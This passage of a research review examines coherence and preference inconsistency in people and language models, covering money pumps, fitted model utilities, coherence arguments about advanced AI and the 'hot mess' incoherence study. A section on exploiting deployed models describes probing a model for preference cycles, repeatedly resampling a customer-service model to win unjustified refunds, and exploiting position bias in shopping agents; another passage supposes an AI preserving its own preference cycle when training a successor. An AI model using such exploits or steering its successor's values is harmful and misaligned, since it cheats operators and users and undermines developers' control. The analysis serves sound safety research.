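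| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 1.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 4.4 |

The last column, calculated from Buchanan and Foster's estimates, suggests that the independence scores partly measure how decisive a model is. Llama's odds hardly respond to anything, including a third option. Gemma's odds respond strongly to returns, so they can change more. Gemma's score corresponds to roughly a fifteenfold change in its odds, but if they fell from 10,000 to 1 to about 650 to 1, it would still make the same choice almost every time. Buchanan and Foster likewise note that the models' rankings stay fairly stable while the strength of their preferences varies more, which matters only when a choice is close.

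Kahneman and Tversky's followers would call any change in the odds between the first two portfolios an error, since adding a third alters neither. Defenders of ecological rationality would reply that menus often carry information. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon rather than steak, then hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, takes this as a sign of a good cook, and switches to steak. But Buchanan and Foster's prompts state the return and risk of every portfolio, so the third gives no information about the other two. At most, the models are following a pattern that works when menus are informative. If so, the effect should shrink when the prompt describes the third portfolio as randomly generated, and grow when it describes the options vaguely.

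### Preferences that do not change the quality of the work

Utilities fitted to a model's choices can contain disturbing rankings. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. GPT-4o's answers never included this rate, which they inferred by fitting utilities to many of its choices. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether such rankings guide a model's behavior in other settings.

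Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: political policies, and saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. Part of this accuracy may come from a preference for saving more lives, because the outcomes in three domains included numbers.

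The researchers then gave each model a writing task, such as an essay or a translation, and said that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in one version and low in another. Other language models judged the two texts without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, and this was no better than chance. Larger differences in utility did not raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

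The models had room to improve on these tasks. Their texts won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged a strong effort, and 61.2 per cent when it called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled". The promised outcome also had some effect. When the prize would fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5 per cent of the time against texts written with no outcome at stake.

Zhou and Ackerman found no effect, which is different from the preference reversal that a researcher in the heuristics-and-biases tradition might compare it to. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people can rank two gambles one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them. No axiom requires an agent to write better essays for causes it prefers, and a human translator may also do equally careful work for every client.

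An ecological explanation would start with the rewards in training. Raters and automatic checks reward good answers whichever cause they benefit, so training does little to teach a model to save its best work for outcomes it ranks highly. It does encourage the model to work harder when asked and to hold back when a task looks harmful. To test this explanation, researchers could train a model on tasks that reward extra effort only when it serves a particular outcome, and see whether the model's effort follows its fitted utilities on new tasks.

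The null result applies to writing quality, and preferences may still guide a model's choices between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility when they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A fitted utility may therefore be a better guide to how an agent would spend a budget than to how hard it would work.

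## What incoherence costs

Training tends to remove habits that lower a model's score, so whether inconsistent choices disappear depends partly on whether they lead to losses. The standard argument that they do is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a fee of 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent accepts each time. It now has A again but is 3 poorer, and after ten such rounds it has lost 30.

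The trader has to know the cycle and keep making offers, and the agent's preferences must stay the same as its losses mount. The simple version also assumes that the agent doesn't look ahead, but foresight protects it only in some cases. Suppose the agent knows there will be three offers and that a refusal ends the dealing. Once it has C, it can see that taking B would lead to taking A, and it prefers C to A, so it stops, having paid 1 for a swap it wanted.

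Now suppose that all three offers will come even if the agent refuses one. The agent will accept the last offer, because the trader always offers something the agent prefers to what it has. It will also accept the second, because that leads to a final option it prefers. So it will end with B if it refuses the first offer and with A if it accepts. If its preference for A over B is worth more than one fee, it accepts all three offers, pays 3 and ends where it started. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, asks for arguments of this stronger kind, in which agents who know in advance what decisions they face still pay for something they could have kept for free.

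### Looking for people who lose money

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), looked for evidence of people repeatedly losing money through cyclic choices. They found 107 articles that mentioned intransitivity together with money pumps or Dutch books (sets of bets that lose whatever happens), but none showed a person losing money this way.

They also searched for the costs of preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. In theory, people who do this are easy to exploit. Suppose a woman prefers lottery A to lottery B but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, swaps it for A, and buys A back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no ticket. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether reversals cost people anything.

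The searches on other violations found even less. None of 200 publications on how an added option changes choices showed that the change left people worse off. Among hundreds of articles on framing, the closest evidence came from negotiation studies, some of them run in business classes where the number of deals could affect students' grades. Describing the issues as gains usually led to more deals, but describing them as losses could lead to higher combined profits. The researchers also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 colleagues for examples. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look, a study in which people's hypothetical bets broke the conjunction rule.

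This is weaker evidence than it seems. An article whose authors never looked for costs would report none whether or not there were any, so the lack of a report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion. That applies to nearly all of the 1,036 articles. Gigerenzer later called the absence of evidence "striking" and described the first group as over 100 studies that reported violations of transitivity, but the search had selected articles by the words they used. Arkes and colleagues were more careful in 2016, writing that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none, and that researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have looked for them, found nothing and been unable to publish.

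The four studies that did look are more informative, and they partly support both sides. Traders could take money from people who reversed their preferences, but most people soon stopped reversing them. In one study, the rate of reversals fell from 33 per cent to about half that after three rounds, and to below 5 per cent after the ninth. In another, one group's reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a third, only 2 of 54 participants still made reversals after three rounds. In the fourth, reversals were already rare and did not become rarer, but the average loss from each fell by 39 per cent.

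Practice without such losses reduces reversals less reliably. Reversals became less common in some repeated auctions, but they did not decline over six rounds of an experiment that used real money and no trader. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's view that experience corrects an error only when the feedback exposes it, as repeated losses to a trader do.

An inconsistency can also harm people other than the person who is inconsistent. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which 27 judges, law professors and other legal professionals read realistic files on two rape cases with DNA evidence. 45 per cent of them found the defendant guilty when the files gave the reliability of the DNA test as probabilities, but only 32 per cent did when the files gave the same information as counts. Among 127 law students the figures were 55 and 33 per cent. Arkes and colleagues use the study to argue that courts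 should present evidence consistently, but it also shows how a framing effect could do serious harm. The jurists would lose nothing by being inconsistent, so they would have little chance to learn from it.

### When coherence and accuracy come apart

A coherent agent can be badly wrong. In an example from Arkes and colleagues, one person thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1 per cent chance that it does. Another thinks there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it does and a 1 per cent chance that it does not. The second person's probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, but they are far closer to the truth. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that about 330,000 people died because Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa held a belief like the first person's and delayed treatment.

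Even so, making probabilities coherent can make them more accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. If it rains, the sum of the squared errors is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and if it stays dry the sum is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Changing the forecasts to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers these sums to 0.32 and 0.72. The error falls by 0.02 either way, which is small compared with the reduction that better evidence about the weather could bring.

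Large differences in accuracy therefore usually come from something other than coherence. For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked academics, almost all economists, about the PSA test, a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy among the 125 participants was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

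The study is less useful as evidence about whether incoherence does harm. Berg and colleagues found that men's beliefs about the test did not explain whether they had taken it. If beliefs did not affect the decision, more consistent or more accurate beliefs could not have improved it.

Some animals may even do better by violating transitivity. Arkes and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Alasdair Houston and others of an animal that uses one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40, and dies if it runs out. It can feed in one of three places:

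| Place | Chance of finding 2 units | Chance of being eaten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 0.001% |
| C | 75% | 0.001% |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal survives best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C.

The animal's choices appear to form a rational cycle because the available pair of places also affects what it can do later. If its future were the same whichever pair was available, each place would have a single value at a given level of reserves, and the best choices could not form a cycle. With C nearby, the animal can stay in the safety of A for longer, because C will restore its reserves quickly if they run low. B restores them slowly, so the animal has to go there sooner. A with C nearby is therefore a different option from A with B nearby. The model shows that an apparent cycle can be sensible, but it doesn't justify paying a trader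 for a series of swaps that ends where it began.

### The accuracy-coherence trade-off

Thorstad (2021), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that agents with limited time and computing power often have to choose between more coherent rules and rules that produce better decisions. In one of his examples, a buyer compares cars by price and then by safety. The simplest rule is to take the cheaper car and use safety only to break ties. A less crude rule is to take the safer car when the prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise.

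| Car | Price | Safety rating | Price minus $500 per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars | $17,000 |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars | $17,350 |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star | $17,300 |

A buyer using the less crude rule picks A over B and B over C because the prices are close and the first car in each pair is safer, but picks C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper. These preferences are cyclic, which the simplest rule could never produce.

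Which rule is better for the buyer depends on how much safety is worth. The last column, which is not in Thorstad's example, values each star at $500, so a lower figure is better. Over the three choices, the cyclic rule loses $350 compared with the best possible choices, while the coherent rule loses $650. But if a star is worth only $100, the coherent rule makes no mistakes and the cyclic rule loses $900. Thorstad claims that the trade-off occurs often, but he supports this with constructed examples like this one rather than measurements of its frequency.

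Switching between rules can also make an agent inconsistent. Thorstad describes a shopper who compares two cereals carefully, buys the better one by habit for some time, and then compares them again. By then her usual brand has become smaller and more expensive, so she changes brands, although neither cereal has changed since the week before. A shopper who used one crude rule every week, such as always buying the higher-quality cereal, would be more consistent but might never switch when the other cereal became the better buy.

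Thorstad reconciles this with the rain example by distinguishing beliefs from the processes that produce them. Moving a given set of probabilities towards coherence improves their accuracy under many measures of accuracy. But an agent may have to adopt a cruder process to become more coherent, and that process may be less accurate.

The same agent could avoid the trade-off by weighing price and safety together every time. Thorstad replies that bounded agents often can't consider everything. This reply is stronger for an agent with a large body of beliefs than for a computer that compares three cars or a program that only has to make two probabilities add up to one. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 3,000 beliefs, which form 4,498,500 pairs. They say that checking one pair a second for eight hours a day would take over six years, but it would take about 156 days, and a computer could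 do it much faster. Checking pairs isn't enough, though, because three beliefs can contradict each other even when each pair is consistent, as when someone thinks that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl and Carl is older than Ann. A set of 3,000 beliefs has about 10⁹⁰³ subsets, so even a computer could not check them one at a time.

### Whether advanced AI will become coherent

Some AI safety researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI systems and to later essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the form that Bales examines, it runs as follows:

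1. An agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a certain loss.
2. Developers and competition will push AI systems to become more capable, and capable systems will avoid such losses.
3. So advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.

The argument works without a trader. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) illustrates it with preferences over pizza, and in the Arbital version the penny paid for each swap can stand for wasted time. An agent that keeps cycling through the same slices could have used that time to get something else it wanted. A software agent that repeatedly switches between two designs would waste time in the same way.

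Bales rejects the first step because no one has constructed a money pump for one of the axioms, continuity, which is his version of the Archimedean axiom. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. This agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk. That may be a poor use of money, but the penny removes a risk of getting C, so the agent is not certain to lose by paying it.

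Completeness is also in dispute. Suppose an agent has no preference between two jobs, X and Y, and a small pay cut in X would not make it prefer Y. It might swap X for Y, then swap Y for X with the pay cut. It can avoid this loss without ever ranking X against Y, by never taking an option that it ranks below one it has already given up. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects more broadly that the theorems people cite for the first step are results about representation, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and do not mention exploitation.

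In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah raises a different problem, arguing that the conclusion tells us very little even if it is true. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes the reason: whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history of behaviour above every other. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It may like bananas best at the first moment, carrots at the second and apples at the third. If so, it has no cycle of preferences and got what it wanted each time.

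Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that these arguments still give a reason to expect pressure in that direction. Both can be right, because the pressure depends on what training rewards. If developers reward a software agent only when its program passes the tests within a time limit, going in circles lowers its score, even if doing so would maximize some utility function. But training does not usually compare a model's choices across conversations, so it puts much less pressure on the model to avoid a cycle of choices spread over three conversations.

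Bales also doubts the second step. Company boards face strong competition but still decide by majority vote, which can produce Condorcet cycles. Perhaps their rivals rarely manage to exploit these cycles, or perhaps the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. People also violate the axioms in ways that many other animals mostly don't, so greater intelligence doesn't automatically make an agent more coherent. For an AI system, immunity to money pumps is of little use if nobody can operate one, and it doesn't protect against lies or threats. The effort of achieving it could instead go into making the system better at spotting fraud.

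An AI system that helps train its successor may have a further reason not to remove a cycle from its preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, making its successor's preferences transitive means giving up at least one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, for example, it may spend resources replacing C with A, the opposite of what the first system wanted.

Bales concludes that exploitability may push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that they meet often or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This weaker claim fits the experiments on preference reversals well. People became more consistent when their inconsistency lost them money to a trader, but we need not suppose that they became consistent about everything else.

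### Exploiting a deployed model

People in those experiments usually changed their behaviour after just a few losses. We can only infer whether language models would do the same, and several differences between models and people suggest that models could be easier to exploit.

A deployed model normally does not learn from a loss. It can detect a bad series of trades within one conversation, because the earlier trades are still in its input, but without a memory feature it starts the next conversation with no record of them. An exploiter can also search for cycles in its preferences in advance by asking thousands of harmless questions, or by testing a private copy if the developer has released the model's weights. No one can test a copy of a human customer. A cycle that works on one copy of a model is also likely to work on every other copy. At a fee of 1 per swap, one round of three swaps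 in each of 10,000 conversations would bring in 30,000, although each conversation would lose only 3.

Random variation also makes a model exploitable, even if its preferences are perfectly transitive. Suppose a customer-service model agrees to an unjustified refund 5 per cent of the time. Someone who asks in 50 separate conversations has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A human clerk would remember the earlier requests and become suspicious.

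Other differences make a money pump harder to run. A model that only gives advice has no assets to lose, so the exploiter needs one that controls a budget or an account and keeps the items it buys between swaps. Single conversations are often too short for many rounds. An operator can set spending limits, require a person to approve trades, and compare records across conversations. The operator might miss a loss of 3 but would probably notice a loss of 30,000, and one who finds the cause can patch every copy at once. The operator may therefore learn from the losses even though the model does not. This works less well when the harm falls on users, as it did on defendants in the study of legal professionals, because the operator's accounts would not show it.

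An exploiter may also have easier methods than a money pump. Some models strongly favour an option because of its position in a list. A seller who knows that a shopping agent favours the first option can list an expensive product first and profit from a single choice. This works whether or not the agent's preferences form a cycle, so the rate of cycles alone is a poor measure of how exploitable a model is.

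Researchers who study models' inconsistent preferences have mostly recorded choices rather than losses, much as researchers did with people. *Moving LLM evaluation forward* (2025) found that most benchmarks measure correspondence and that there was no large benchmark for coherence. But a coherence benchmark alone would not measure losses. To measure them directly, researchers could identify cycles in a model's preferences in separate conversations, then give the model a budget and have a trader charge it for each swap around a cycle. A control group would receive the same number of offers, but those offers would not form a cycle. The researchers could vary whether the trader stops making offers after a refusal and whether the model remembers earlier conversations. If a model without memory stopped paying during each conversation but started again in the next, that would show it could recognize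 a bad deal but had not learned to avoid one.

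## Which deviations further training removes

A language model that pays a trader in one conversation after another will keep paying until further training penalizes it. Whether further training removes its other deviations depends on whether they are errors, adaptations or imitations. An error should become rarer as models become more capable, as long as training exposes it. An adaptation should last as long as the training environment rewards it. An imitation should depend on the training text and the human raters, and it could grow stronger with capability, since a better network copies people more accurately.

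Researchers have seldom changed a model's training and measured the effect on a single deviation. They mostly compare small models with large ones, or old models with new ones, and these differ in size, training text and tuning all at once. Such comparisons show which deviations have disappeared but give only weak evidence of why.

### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. They tested a large model, a smaller version and an older model from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Ten questions concerned beliefs, including the Linda problem, the selection task and base rates. The other six concerned preferences, including Kahneman and Tversky's two gambles. The researchers asked each question 100 times and classified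 the answers as rational, human-like (the deviation that most people show) or other.

| Large model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers, out of 10 | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Smaller and older models answered questions about beliefs less rationally. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave mostly rational answers to five belief questions, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. On questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more human-like and less rational answers. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. Across all four families, a large model was 41 percentage points more likely than its predecessor to answer a belief question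 rationally, and 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. Compared with its smaller version, it was 24 points more likely to be rational on belief questions and 33 points less likely on preference questions.

On the two gambles, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the human pattern in all 100 runs, taking the sure gain but gambling on the loss. Llama 3 70B, which did worst on beliefs, took the sure option both times in every run. Both gambles appeared in the same prompt, so the models could have compared them and found that the final sums were equal. But the prompt included an instruction to treat the two scenarios as completely separate, which discouraged the comparison.

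All four large models also gave the human answer in every run to a question based on Daniel Ellsberg's work on ambiguity. In Ellsberg's problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer the first urn whether betting on red or on black. No single probability can justify both choices, because if the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below one half, the chance of drawing black must be above it. Someone who suspects that the owner filled the second urn to make bettors lose could defend preferring the first urn both times, but only if the owner knew in advance which colour would pay.

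Six preference questions are a small sample. Asking each one 100 times reliably shows how a model answers those six, but not how it would answer others. The comparison by size is also flawed for the GPT family, where Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4. GPT-4o came out a year later and scored slightly higher on the knowledge test MMLU (88.7 against 86.5).

They looked for the same split in two financial tasks, using the six models that could read charts. In the first task, the models saw 40 values of a series and forecast later ones. Each value was ρ times the one before plus a random shock, so ρ measured how persistent the series was. If ρ is 0.4 and the last value was 50, the best forecast of the next value is 20, but someone who thinks ρ is 0.7 will forecast 35. The smaller models overestimated ρ, as people do, especially when it was low. The large models'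 forecasts of the next value were close to correct, but they too overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead. Giving them a fuller description of the process made their forecasts of the next value worse, which did not happen with people. So even for beliefs, greater size removed the deviation in only some versions of the task.

The second task gives weaker support than Bini and colleagues suggest. The models saw a stock's price chart and decided how much to invest, and the researchers measured how far the decision depended on eye-catching returns. They report that larger models depended on these returns more, as people do. But by their own estimates, only Claude 3 Opus invested more when the eye-catching returns were good. The effect was still slightly negative for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though less so than for the smaller models.

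### Where the split might come from

Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computing power may help large models answer statistical questions correctly, and that training on human ratings may pull their preferences towards those of the raters. If the second conjecture is right, the models' deviations in preference imitate the raters' own, and more training on human ratings should strengthen them.

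The study can't test the second conjecture, because developers had tuned all 12 models on human ratings. Other evidence is mixed. Purely pretrained networks have a slight advantage in predicting people's choices, and Itzhak and colleagues found evidence that biases originate mainly in pretraining. Both findings count against the conjecture. Cheung and colleagues did find a bias that came from chatbot tuning, but people don't share it.

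Learning from the published literature could produce the same split without raters. Textbooks explain why "feminist bank teller" is the wrong answer to the Linda problem. For the two gambles, they usually report what people choose, and neither choice is wrong on its own. A model that had learned this literature would answer the belief questions correctly and the preference questions as people do, and a model that had learned more of it would show a wider gap.

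One of Bini and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They gave the models a summary of prospect theory and told them to act as rational investors and avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions related to the theory, the share of rational answers was about 29 percentage points lower than with the rational-investor instruction alone, and the share of human-like answers was about 20 points higher. Yechiam and Tarabeih saw a similar effect when they gave models an abstract about loss aversion, but their prompt told the models to use only that text, whereas Bini and colleagues explicitly told theirs to do the opposite of what the text described.

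Other instructions had small effects. Asking a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs. Asking it to be an ordinary retail investor lowered them by 3.9 points on preferences and had no clear effect on beliefs. The first instruction worked no better when it included a four-step recipe for computing expected utility. These models could recite the theory, so ignorance of it can't be the main reason for their choices.

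One can also apply Stanovich and West's argument about more able people to the split between belief and preference results, although Bini and colleagues do not. If more able respondents tend towards the better answer, the belief results support the textbook norms, and the preference results suggest that expected utility theory is the wrong norm for these six questions. The second conclusion is hard to accept, because most of the questions describe small worlds with stated outcomes, where even Gigerenzer accepts the axioms.

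The argument from ability is also weaker for models than for people. Slovic and Tversky proposed that people who understand a rule better come to accept it. But a model can get better at statistics because training grades its answers, while its preferences between gambles come from accounts of what people chose. In that case, its ability is not evidence that its preferences are sound. The belief results have the same weakness, because the answers of a model trained towards an answer key will fit whatever norm the key assumes.

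### Newer models and newly written questions

The study by Knipper and colleagues is a useful check because it used new problems instead of the classic ones. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios, filled in the specifics of each in 25 ways, and presented every version at five levels of detail. They tested 45 models, including several from 2025. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not show the bias.

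| Model | Availability | Framing | Prospect theory | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49 | 13 | 37 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 36 | 62 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95 | 60 | 66 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 98 | 56 | 63 | 41 |
| QwQ 32B, trained to reason | 97 | 82 | 77 | 59 |
| o4-mini, trained to reason | 98 | 94 | 81 | 72 |

Availability bias nearly disappears as models grow. In a typical test item, a model is asked whether to fly or drive after a friend has described an emergency landing, and it can answer if it knows the accident statistics. Framing bias declines more slowly with size but drops sharply in models trained to reason. In Knipper and colleagues' example, one surgeon has an 11 per cent mortality rate and another an 83 per cent success rate. Converting the first figure to an 89 per cent success rate shows that the first surgeon has the better record. Both deviations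 shrink once a model has the relevant knowledge or does the calculation, as one would expect of errors.

Larger models mostly did better in the prospect-theory column, but this may not contradict Bini and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Knipper and colleagues' sample item offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 on average, and they count the sure option as biased. But ordinary caution can justify choosing it. For someone with 60 coins whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, the expected utility is 5.08 for the sure option and 4.91 for the gamble. The higher scores may therefore show that larger models give more weight to average payoffs, which is compatible with treating equal outcomes differently when a question describes them as gains or losses.

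Representativeness barely changed with model size in the Qwen2.5 models, and the norm used to score it may be wrong. The sample item introduces an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in a dress shirt, and asks which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count "the one in the dress shirt" as biased because they consider both answers equally likely. But if overalls are 20 times as common among electricians as among therapists, and dress shirts are five times as common among therapists, the odds are 100 to 1 that the person in the dress shirt is the therapist. There is no reason to expect training to remove a correct inference. The reasoning models' higher scores may mean that they have learned to give the answers examiners want about stereotypes, rather than that they judge probabilities better.

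The scoring adds some uncertainty. A program inferred each answer from the model's free text, and an answer that chose none of the options still counted as unbiased. Very small models can gain points this way.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) and found biases in all of them. On opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent by chance. Prompts designed to reduce bias made these choices depend much less on position, a gain of 40.5 points on the researchers' measure. But such prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on anchoring, base rates and similar problems.

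A habit that a sentence in the prompt can suppress is probably easy to train away, because the network can already answer without it. Huang and colleagues also located patterns of internal activity associated with prompts that encourage a bias, and subtracted them while the model was answering. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent. Llama's scores on other tests barely fell, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers suppressed its judgment biases. That might mean the habit helps the model with other tasks, as an adaptation would, or only that the intervention was crude.

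### Errors that change from run to run

Deviations can also be random, and capability may affect these differently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He used "coherence" to mean roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what an agent does. He had five scientists rank 60 animals, people, organizations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and six others rank them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

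Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot and listed several reasons for doubt. The raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. They may also have judged clever creatures incoherent only because they did not understand what those creatures were doing. And an agent can become less coherent while becoming more effective. If one agent applies 80 per cent of an ability of 10 to its goal, and another applies 30 per cent of an ability of 100, the second applies nearly four times as much ability.

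Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. With Sohl-Dickstein among them, they split a model's error into squared statistical bias and variance, assumed no noise, and defined

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions).

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means all its error comes from variation around a correct average answer.

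This is variance over repeated runs, not over training samples as in the contests between heuristics. Hägele and colleagues ran a finished model on the same question, usually at least 30 times, without retraining it. They sampled its words afresh each time and, on multiple-choice tests, varied the worked examples in the prompt. Take-the-best has no variance of this kind, because it gives the same answer every time once the order of the cues is fixed.

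The measure also has little to do with the axioms. A model that always rates "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" scores 0, so it counts as perfectly coherent even though it breaks the conjunction rule in every run.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error due to variance, so it can rise while the model improves. On coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each program by which of a set of tests it passed. If a model's programs fail a given test in a proportion p of runs, the squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is p. The share due to variance is therefore 1 − p, which rises as the model fails less often.

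| Runs that fail the test | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

From the first row to the last, failures fall by a factor of nine and the variance returns to its starting value, but error-incoherence rises from 10 to 90 per cent. Over many tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread. It is zero for a model that always fails the same tenth of the tests and always passes the others.

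Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing software, and answering questions about, for example, whether an AI would accept being shut down. On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

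In Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though those results were very noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks had lower squared bias (systematic error) and lower variance (inconsistency), but squared bias fell faster with size.

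Averaging answers reduces random error without further training. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and does not change the bias. In the middle row of the table, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.025 and error-incoherence from 50 to 9 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with o4-mini. However, averaging is seldom possible when an agent's actions are irreversible.

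Making the models' answers more consistent would not have removed the deviation on the two gambles. Three of the four large models in Bini and colleagues' study gave the human pattern in all 100 runs, so by the standard of expected utility their deviation was all bias and no variance. The questions were short and asked for only a brief explanation, and a fairly low randomness setting also reduced variation between runs. Inconsistencies in long tasks may be random even if those in short questionnaires are not.

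Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. Greater capability reduces only the first. Suppose developers want a model to choose consistently between gambles, but raters reward human-like choices. The resulting deviation is the second kind of bias, and a more capable model trained on the same ratings would show it more reliably.

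### The dispute over the hot mess

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objects that the word "incoherence" misleads readers. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever fails, but it counts as almost completely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken program that gives the same answer to everything counts as coherent. He adds that in most of the experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so, and that a small network's failure to imitate an optimizer reflects a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

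One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the hastily written accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He said that companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to control how it divides into bias and variance. Even a very capable model will sometimes fail, and the paper is about what those failures will look like. He would prefer the model in RobertM's example, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary from run to run.

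On the effect of size, Sohl-Dickstein says more intelligent systems were more incoherent in two of three settings. One of the two is his 2023 survey, which measured opinions, and the other is the experiment with small imitation optimizers. Only the third setting involved language models, and its results were mixed. He trusts trends measured in simple systems more than thought experiments as a guide to very capable systems. That may be reasonable when several systems show the same trend, which they do for length but not for size. The paper's revised summary therefore describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

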